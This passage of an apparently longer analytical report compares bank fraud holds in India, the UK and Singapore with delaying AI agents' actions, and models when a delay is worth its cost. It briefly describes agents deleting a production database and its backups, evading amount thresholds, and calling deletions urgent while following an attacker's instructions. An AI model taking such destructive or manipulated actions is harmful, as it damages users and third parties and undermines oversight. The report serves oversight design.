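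RBI would exempt payments to merchants, because banks vet merchants beforehand and payment networks usually have a way to reverse a disputed charge. Transfers between ordinary accounts lack these safeguards. Recurring payments and cheques would also be exempt.

The proposed hold covers transfers to every payee, although payers could exempt people they trust by adding them to a list, or exempt a single urgent transfer. Some press reports, including Outlook Business' *RBI Proposes 1-Hour Delay for Transactions Above ₹10,000 to Fight Digital Fraud* and Moneylife's *RBI’s Proposed Digital Payment Safeguards* (2026), wrongly described the hold as applying only to new payees, possibly because someone who had listed their family and landlord would mostly encounter it when paying somebody new.

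### What the threshold would catch

The paper confirms press reports that transactions above 10,000 rupees make up about 45 per cent of reported fraud cases but about 98.5 per cent of the money taken. If those shares held for 2025, the average loss was about 179,000 rupees per case above the threshold and about 2,200 below it.

In the share-of-protection calculation, $s$ would be 0.985 and $r$ would be close to 1, since a computer can compare an amount with 10,000 without error. The hold would therefore keep about 98.5 per cent of the protection of holding every transfer. But any threshold on the amount catches a larger share of the money than of the cases, because it selects large payments. The rule's efficiency depends on how many honest transfers it also catches.

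RBI does not give that number. Most Indian payments go through the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), an instant system that people use on their phones, and most of them are small. According to RBI, UPI accounted for 85.5 per cent of payments by number in the second half of 2025, but only 9.5 per cent by value. The average transfer through NEFT, an older system for bank transfers, was about 37 times as large as the average UPI payment. Many UPI payments also go to merchants and would be exempt. The share of payments held would probably be small, but these figures are not enough to calculate it.

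NDTV reports over 22.6 billion UPI payments in March 2026. If even 1 per cent of them had qualified for a hold, banks would have held about 226 million transfers that month. Reported frauds above the threshold averaged about 105,000 a month in 2025 across all digital payments, so banks would have held more than 2,000 transfers for each reported fraud.

Bankers broadly accepted the idea but wanted a higher threshold, of 25,000 rupees or more, according to Rediff's *RBI UPI Delay Plan Gets Banker Backing* (2026). RBI reports that nearly 92 per cent of the money lost to fraud goes in transactions above 50,000 rupees, so the share above 25,000 must lie between about 92 and 98.5 per cent. Raising the threshold from 10,000 to 25,000 rupees would therefore have spared every honest transfer between those amounts, while reducing the share of fraud losses covered by at most about 6.5 percentage points.

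### What RBI has decided since

On 23 November 2026 RBI published draft rules that drop the mandatory one-hour hold, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026). A week later, Business Today's *A 'kill switch' for your bank account?* (2026) still listed delayed credit among the measures under consideration, but its list matches the four options in the April paper, not the November draft. Mithun MK's *Banks must offer 'Stop Switch', trusted-person check to curb payment fraud* reports that the draft is open for comment until 14 December and that most of it would take effect on 1 July 2027.

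One of the new measures replaces the delay with an approval prompt. Customers could name a trusted adult who must approve any transfer above an amount the customer chooses. If that person does not approve within an hour, the bank cancels the transfer, whereas under the April proposal it would have gone through if nobody objected. RBI reasoned in April that a trusted person is unlikely to be under the same pressure as the account holder. However, a legitimate transfer may have to wait if the trusted person is busy.

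The measure does not cover UPI, the system that carries most payments. It is also voluntary, so it leaves out everyone who never signs up, and many of them will be people who don't expect to fall for a scam.

Banks would also have to offer a "stop switch" that blocks every new payment from the account with one tap. Existing standing payments and loan instalments would continue, and money could still come in. The switch helps only after somebody has noticed a problem.

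### The UK's rule

British banks used to have until the end of the next business day to make or refuse a payment. Since 30 October 2024 they have been able to take up to 72 hours more. CMS's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)* explains that the payer's bank can do this only if it has established reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by a third party. The bank must tell the customer about the delay and how to end it, and compensate them for any resulting interest or late-payment fees, according to the UK government's *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters* (2024).

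The compensation gives banks a reason not to hold payments carelessly, but it covers only interest and late fees. A customer who loses a used car to another buyer because the money came late would not be compensated for that loss.

UK Finance, the banks' trade association, had asked for this power in a reply to questions from the Treasury. That reply is the source of the widely quoted figure that banks raise alerts on 0.04 to 0.2 per cent of payments. It is undated, but its contents suggest it was written in 2022, so the figure describes practice before the new rule. The figure also covers mostly short delays, because the bank holds each flagged payment while an employee reviews it, and most holds end the same day.

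The reply gives these percentages as odds as low as one in 6.8 million, which cannot be right. An alert rate of 0.04 per cent is one payment in 2,500, and 0.2 per cent is one in 500. A customer who makes 20 payments a month would trigger an alert once every two to ten years. UK Finance then assumes that a tenth of alerts would need more time than the old deadline allowed, or between one payment in 5,000 and one in 25,000.

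By either measure, banks are far more selective than a delay on agents is likely to be. Anthropic classed 0.8 per cent of agent actions as irreversible, which is four to 20 times the banks' alert rate.

The extra 72 hours matter for only a few frauds. At one bank that already held payments past the deadline, 92 per cent of confirmed scams were discovered on the day of the alert and about 5 per cent after the next day. Those that take longer to discover are often investment and romance scams, where the victim trusts the criminal more than the bank. In one case, a customer stayed hostile when a police officer called about an investment, and recognised the danger only after a second visit the following day. Police forces had agreed to report back on such referrals within 72 hours, but the old deadline did not give banks that long to wait.

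### Losses prevented and customers inconvenienced

No published evaluation appears to show how much money the UK rule has saved or how many legitimate payments it has delayed. The government's announcement gives an estimate of £460 million lost to fraud in the previous year, but this doesn't measure the rule's effect. UK Finance credits a related scheme, in which bank staff call the police about suspicious payments, with preventing more than £200 million in losses since 2016. That figure combines the effects of the delay and the police response.

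The best evidence on inconvenience comes from a bank that never held payments beyond the next day. It resolved 62 per cent of its alerts in that time and reversed the payments in the other 38 per cent. Customers sent the payment again in 8 per cent of all cases. In the remaining 30 per cent, the bank never learned what happened. Some customers may have realised they were being scammed, some may have abandoned a legitimate purchase, and others may have paid through a different company with weaker checks. A developer who counts cancelled agent actions as prevented harm would likewise not know whether those actions were harmful or whether users completed them another way.

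### A fixed threshold or case-by-case suspicion

| | India's proposed hold | The UK's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An amount above 10,000 rupees | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud |
| Length | One hour | Up to 72 hours past the old deadline |
| Share of payments held | Not published | Probably well below 0.2 per cent |
| How customers can avoid it | By exempting the payee or the transfer | By satisfying the bank |
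| Who bears the cost of waiting | Payer and recipient | The bank, for interest and late fees |

A threshold misses hardly any large frauds, and customers can predict when it will apply. But payers can't tell from a hold whether a transfer is suspicious. If more than 2,000 honest transfers wait for every fraudulent one, payers will learn to ignore the one-hour delay or to exempt everyone they pay. RBI itself warned that fraudsters could persuade victims to use the exemption.

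A bank employee who phones about one suspicious payment can give a specific reason to doubt it, so the customer is more likely to listen. But the bank has to spot the payment first. In 2021, about one in 10,000 transfers on the UK's instant payment system were part of a scam, despite the alerts. UK Finance doesn't count the scams that banks prevented, so the share of scams that banks recognise is unknown.

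Both systems miss small frauds. Scams involving purchases of less than £300 made up 45 per cent of British cases in an analysis of seven firms, and UK Finance expects few of them to stand out from normal spending. Purchase scams of all sizes accounted for 15 per cent of the money lost, so missing the small ones adds little to total losses.

The two triggers can also work together. RBI's proposal used the threshold to delay a transfer for an hour, and suspicion to decide what the bank did during that hour. India's Supreme Court has since pushed banks to suspend transfers that do not fit a customer's past behaviour (Business Standard, *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability*, 2026), which is closer to the British approach.

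In Singapore, certain events trigger a delay. According to RBI, banks there must impose a cooling-off period of at least 12 hours when a customer sets up banking on a new device, resets important login details or first pays a new payee. These events are as easy to detect as an amount, and they may be fairly rare, since UK Finance estimates that new payees account for about 10 per cent of British payments. Moneylife points out that fraudsters respond by persuading victims to add the account in advance. An agent's harness could similarly delay the first email to any new address.

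### Where the comparison with agents fails

A bank can identify which transfers to delay almost perfectly by setting a threshold on the amount. This would work as well only for AI agents that spend money, because an email or a shell command has no number that indicates how much harm it could do.

Fraudsters can also split payments into amounts just below the threshold. Stealing 179,000 rupees this way would take 18 transfers. According to UK Finance, criminals already split stolen money like this when they move it on, sometimes with bots. Limits on totals are harder to evade. The November draft would let customers cap what they send to one payee or in one day, and in April RBI suggested a yearly ceiling of 2.5 million rupees on what an account may receive without extra review. An agent that makes an honest mistake would stay under a threshold only by accident, but one that follows an attacker's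 instructions may do so on purpose.

The biggest difference is that in a bank fraud, the person who can cancel the transfer is the victim, who believes the criminal. UK Finance describes a 76-year-old customer who lost £262,000 in an investment scam. The bank blocked the account several times, and each time the customer went to the branch to have the block removed, even after the police had come. The customer realised it was a scam only when the criminal stopped replying.

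An hour is short compared with the time victims take to report scams. Customers of one large British bank took nearly six days on average to report a scam by someone posing as the police or bank staff, and 53 days to report an investment scam. In India, "digital arrest" scams, which keep victims under pressure for hours or days, led to over 21,900 complaints between January and August 2026, involving more than 6.4 billion rupees. Moneylife expects a one-hour delay to do little against them.

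An agent's user has usually not been deceived and would gladly cancel a payment to the wrong company, so users may cancel a larger share of the harmful actions they look at than bank customers do. But a bank customer knows about the transfer because they just made it, while an agent's user may not learn about an email until after the agent has sent it.

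## When a delay is worth its cost

Delaying actions selectively requires a rule for when the protection is worth the wait. Economists studied much the same problem in the 1970s, using forests and roads as examples.

### Why waiting has special value before an irreversible choice

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) studied irreversible choices. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners usually replace each uncertain benefit with its average and compare the averages. Henry proved that this method leads them to make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk, because it ignores what they could learn by waiting.

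An example adapted from OECD's *Quasi-option value* shows why. Suppose the owner of a forest can clear it for farming now, clear it later or keep it. Clearing it now is worth 200. Keeping it for now and clearing it later is worth 140. Keeping it for good is worth 320 in total if it turns out to contain valuable genetic information and 60 if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely.

Keeping the forest for good is worth 190 on average, so clearing it at once looks better in the usual comparison. But an owner who waits will learn whether the forest is valuable, then keep it if it is (320) or clear it if it is ordinary (140). Waiting is therefore worth 230 on average. If the owner learned nothing by waiting, it would be worth only 190, and clearing at once would be better.

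The gain from learning is the average of the best choices minus the best of the average choices:

$$E[\max(K, D)] - \max(E[K], E[D])$$

Here $K$ is the value of keeping the forest, $D$ the value of clearing it later, and $E$ means the average over the possible outcomes. The gain from learning is 230 − 190 = 40, where 190 is the best that waiting could achieve without new information. This gain can never be negative, because the owner can always ignore what they learn. Waiting costs the owner 10, because clearing at once is worth 200 rather than 190. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, applied the same comparison to business investment: a firm should commit only when waiting costs more than the information it expects to gain is worth.

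Irreversibility matters because people can't use what they learn afterwards to undo the action. If a landowner could cheaply restore a forest after clearing it, they could clear it immediately and correct the mistake later. Similarly, an agent can edit a file immediately if the user can restore the old version the next day.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, adds that the option to postpone a choice is valuable only if the decision-maker learns something by waiting and can still change course. For an agent, this means somebody has to check the action during the delay and be able to cancel it. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) similarly concludes that checking whether an agent's plan still works is valuable only if the result could change what the agent does.

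Some software delays an action until relevant new information is available, rather than for a fixed time. *CoAgent* (2026) describes a system for several agents that work on the same data. The system holds each external email or payment until every agent ahead in the queue has finished, because their work could still make the action wrong.

Charlier shows in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* that the case for waiting can disappear when acting is the only way to get information, and uses the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. An agent that has to publish a web page before testing it is in a similar position. A delay gives someone time to notice that it is the wrong page, but no one can find out whether the page works until it is published.

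### A rule for a single action

Suppose an action is wrong with probability $p$ and would then cause a loss $L$. If it is wrong, there is a chance $q$ that the delay leads someone to cancel it. Without a delay, the expected loss is $pL$. With one, it is $p(1-q)L$. The delay therefore saves $pLq$ on average, and it is worthwhile when this exceeds the cost of waiting, $C$:

$$p \times L \times q > C$$

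$L$ is the loss that remains after any repair, plus the cost of the repair. It is usually small for a reversible action and can be large for an irreversible one. If nobody checks the action, $q$ is zero and no delay is worthwhile, however large the loss. The rule assumes that people don't cancel correct actions by mistake. If they do, the resulting harm counts towards $C$.

American courts use a similar comparison to decide whether someone was negligent. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula, a person is at fault for skipping a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm times the size of the loss. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies this formula to safeguards for AI, including human oversight. The rule for delays also includes $q$ because a delay prevents only some of the harm.

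*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models the cost of waiting when agents can interrupt a shared human with questions. Each task has a cost for every period it remains unfinished, and that cost is higher for urgent tasks. Interrupting the person has a separate cost, and so does the time they take to answer.

### Three one-minute delays

The figures in this example are invented. An agent's action has a 0.5 per cent chance of being wrong, and if the agent waits one minute before acting, 30 per cent of wrong actions are cancelled. Waiting costs \$1 if the user watches and \$0.02 if the agent works unattended.

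| Action | Loss if it is wrong | Expected saving from the delay | Worthwhile if the user watches? | Worthwhile if unattended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a file | \$1 | \$0.0015 | No | No |
| Emailing a customer | \$200 | \$0.30 | No | Yes |
| Making a payment | \$20,000 | \$30 | Yes | Yes |

The payment is always worth delaying, the email is worth delaying only if nobody has to wait, and the edit is never worth delaying. With these probabilities, a delay is worthwhile when the possible loss exceeds about \$667 if a user is watching, or about \$13 if the agent is unattended.

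The results for the edit and the payment hold even if the estimates are far off. The saving on the edit would have to be 13 times as large to justify even the cheaper wait, and the saving on the payment is 30 times the cost of the more expensive wait. The result for the email is more sensitive to the estimates. If 2 per cent of the agent's emails were wrong instead of 0.5 per cent, the delay would save \$1.20 and also be worthwhile for a user who is watching.

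The example also assumes that someone catches 30 per cent of wrong actions even when the user is away, which is realistic only if a monitor or another person checks them. For the unattended email, the delay is worthwhile only if the chance of cancellation is at least 2 per cent. Calling the user back would raise both that chance and the cost. If switching away from other work and back takes three minutes at \$1 a minute, the check costs \$3, which is ten times what the delay saves on the email but a tenth of what it saves on the payment.

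The rule treats each action separately, although several agents may be waiting for the same person. Wang and colleagues prove that no policy that considers each task on its own can be optimal in general, because every question delays the others. In their simulations of 864 sets of three or four tasks, a policy that estimated how pairs of tasks delay each other reduced costs by 18 to 31 per cent on average compared with three standard rules. A company could more simply delay fewer actions when its reviewers are busy. Wang and colleagues mention that when staffing is tight, the restaurant-booking company OpenTable already adjusts the thresholds at which its customer-service agents refer cases to staff.

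### When waiting does more harm than acting

Now suppose an agent that guards a company's computers detects an attack on a server and prepares to disconnect it from the network. Every minute of waiting costs \$500 in stolen or damaged data. Outsiders will notice the disconnection because customers lose their service, and the company can't recover the orders it misses. If the alarm is false, those lost orders cost \$2,000. With the same invented probabilities as before, a one-minute delay saves \$3 and costs about \$500, so the agent should act at once.

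That conclusion depends on the alarm being reliable. Waiting costs \$500 only if the attack is real, and a person with a minute to check may notice that it isn't. If more than about 45 per cent of alarms were false, the delay would be worthwhile.

In the forest example, waiting keeps both options open, but here waiting itself causes irreversible harm. The OECD makes the same point about climate policy, where governments that wait for better science may allow irreversible warming. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) tells evaluators to judge agents partly on how quickly they contain a threat, since ransomware and data theft can get worse within seconds or minutes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists automatic shutdown of infected systems as a defence against cyberattacks, with backup systems to keep critical operations running. These backup systems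 also reduce the loss from a false alarm.

Delaying an agent's action can prolong the harm it is meant to stop. In *Agentic RDZ*, Nguyen, Gemmi and colleagues (2026) used radio equipment to run a 5G network on frequencies next to those of a simulated satellite ground station, which the network must not disturb. In ten trials, they changed the network's settings so that it caused too much interference. In a typical trial, the interference was nearly seven times the permitted limit when AI agents detected it. The agents took a median of 74 seconds to find the cause, choose which of the network's frequencies to switch off, make the change and check the result. A one-minute delay before the change would have left the station exposed for almost twice as long.

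Nguyen and colleagues therefore leave immediate protection to a simple program with no language model. It checks the interference every tenth of a second and switches off frequencies chosen in advance if the interference exceeds the limit. They designed it to act within 0.2 seconds. The slower agents can then look for a less disruptive solution. In the trials, the agents' solution kept 76 per cent of the network's capacity, whereas the standard response would have shut the experiment down.

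A company could protect its servers in the same way by having people decide before an emergency which servers an agent may disconnect and which alarms justify it. The exception should not depend on the agent's own claim that an action is urgent, because an agent that is mistaken or following an attacker's instructions could call a deletion urgent. Nguyen and colleagues guard against bad decisions by having a separate program check every action the agents propose against fixed limits.

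### Why the type of action is not enough

Many published rules use the type of action as a trigger. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent ask a person whenever an action is irreversible, its chance of success is too low, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. An agent following this rule would stop to ask before permanently deleting a worthless temporary file. It would also stop before disconnecting the server if disconnection were on its list of irreversible actions, however much damage the attack did in the meantime.

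The type of action also doesn't distinguish the email from the payment. *CoAgent* classes both as irreversible, but in the example a user who is watching should wait for the payment and not for the email. Reversibility classes like those of Waghmare and Sufi give some information about $L$, but almost none about how likely the action is to be wrong, whether anyone will check it, or what the wait costs.

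Developers can't estimate all four quantities for every tool call, but they can decide whether to delay an action based on its type and a few facts that the harness can obtain. For example, a rule could delay hard-to-reverse actions when the likely loss exceeds \$667 if the user is present or \$13 if the user is away, and exempt a short list of emergency actions.

The loss is often the hardest part to estimate. When an agent deleted PocketOS's database, it also deleted the backups on the same storage volume. Railway had documented that wiping a volume deletes its backups, but Botcrawl points out that most customers would expect a backup to survive. A user who expected that would have greatly underestimated the loss. Better estimates may matter more than a more sophisticated rule. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which the value of waiting affected the decision much less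 than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

### Who waits and who bears the harm

The rule counts everyone's losses, but the person who decides whether to keep a delay may bear only some of them. Suppose the \$200 loss from a wrong email comes from the agent sending one customer's private details to another. The user loses \$10 of time apologising, and the customer whose details leaked loses the other \$190. For the user, an unattended delay saves 1.5 cents on average and costs two, so it makes sense to switch it off. When the customer's loss is included, the delay saves 30 cents on average, which is more than the two cents it costs.

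OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage that also disrupted PocketOS's customers, who had not chosen the agent and could not have delayed its actions.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this problem for companies that check their AI systems' work. A company that bears only a fraction of the harm checks too little, and its checking falls towards zero as that fraction does. Checking also produces tools and knowledge that other companies can use without paying, so each company has another reason to leave the checking to others. *Delegation Rights* (2026) finds that when users rather than platforms control which agents may act in their accounts, users and agent makers invest more in useful agents but still don't fully account for the risks to third parties.

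Competition between vendors can make this worse. With the invented probabilities, delays prevent one mistake per 667 actions held, so a watching user waits about 11 hours for each mistake prevented. Someone who compares two agents for an afternoon will notice the waiting but probably won't see a prevented mistake. The vendor with the shorter delays will look better, especially to users who already turn off approval prompts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies that invest heavily in reducing risk can lose business to less cautious competitors. Its example is a company that postpones a model's release to run more tests, but a vendor that slows down its agents faces similar pressure.

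However, competition can also increase spending on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a company that supplies a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Accidents cost the agencies money through penalties and damaged reputations. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, so the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The supplier may spend too little, because the agencies don't pay it for the full benefit of a safer model.

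By this reasoning, a travel agency might want to delay its agent's bookings even if the supplier had no reason to offer the feature. But the result applies only to harm that the agencies pay for. Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers, and the model doesn't cover catastrophic risks. The model also assumes that safety spending never makes the product less useful, but a delay makes an agent less useful to someone waiting for it. Competition is therefore less likely to encourage delays than the safety training Tsoy has in mind.

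### How far reputation and liability help

Damage to a vendor's reputation can push it to add a delay. Jacobs reports that Railway had been promoting AI coding agents to its customers. Railway extended its 48-hour delay to cover those agents within about a week after the PocketOS founder publicly described the deletion. But as Botcrawl observes, the safer design came only after a customer had lost production data. This pressure also depends on people noticing the harm and knowing whose product caused it. For example, a customer whose details went to a stranger may never learn that an agent sent them.

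Liability can encourage precautions if vendors expect to pay for the harm they cause. In the email example, a user who had to compensate the customer in full would count the whole \$200 and keep the unattended delay. Under Hand's formula, a court might find a vendor negligent for not delaying a \$20,000 payment when the delay would have cost a dollar. *Operational Agency* suggests that an AI system's risk assessments could serve as evidence, so a victim could show in court that a vendor's software had rated a payment as risky and sent it immediately anyway.

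It is often unclear who should pay when an agent causes harm. The PocketOS deletion involved Anthropic's model, Cursor's coding tool, Railway's interface and an access token on the customer's own machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes more generally that several parties share responsibility and that victims may struggle to trace the harm to a particular design choice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that major AI developers would be unable to pay for the harm they cause, and considers short-term competitive pressure a bigger problem. It also argues that courts are unlikely to hold developers liable for harm from interactions among many agents, because the causes are hard to establish.

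Regulators could instead fine companies for accidents or require a minimum level of safety. In Tsoy's model, both increase safety spending but reduce profits, and very strict rules can lead companies to stop using the AI model or its supplier to leave the market. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* favours mandatory insurance and strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was not careless.

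Liability can also lead to too much delay. A vendor that pays for accidents but not for its users' waiting time has a reason to delay everything. British banks have a limited incentive not to delay, since they must compensate customers for interest and late fees when they hold a payment. A vendor that owed its users compensation for each unnecessary wait would likewise have to weigh the cost of delays against the cost of accidents.
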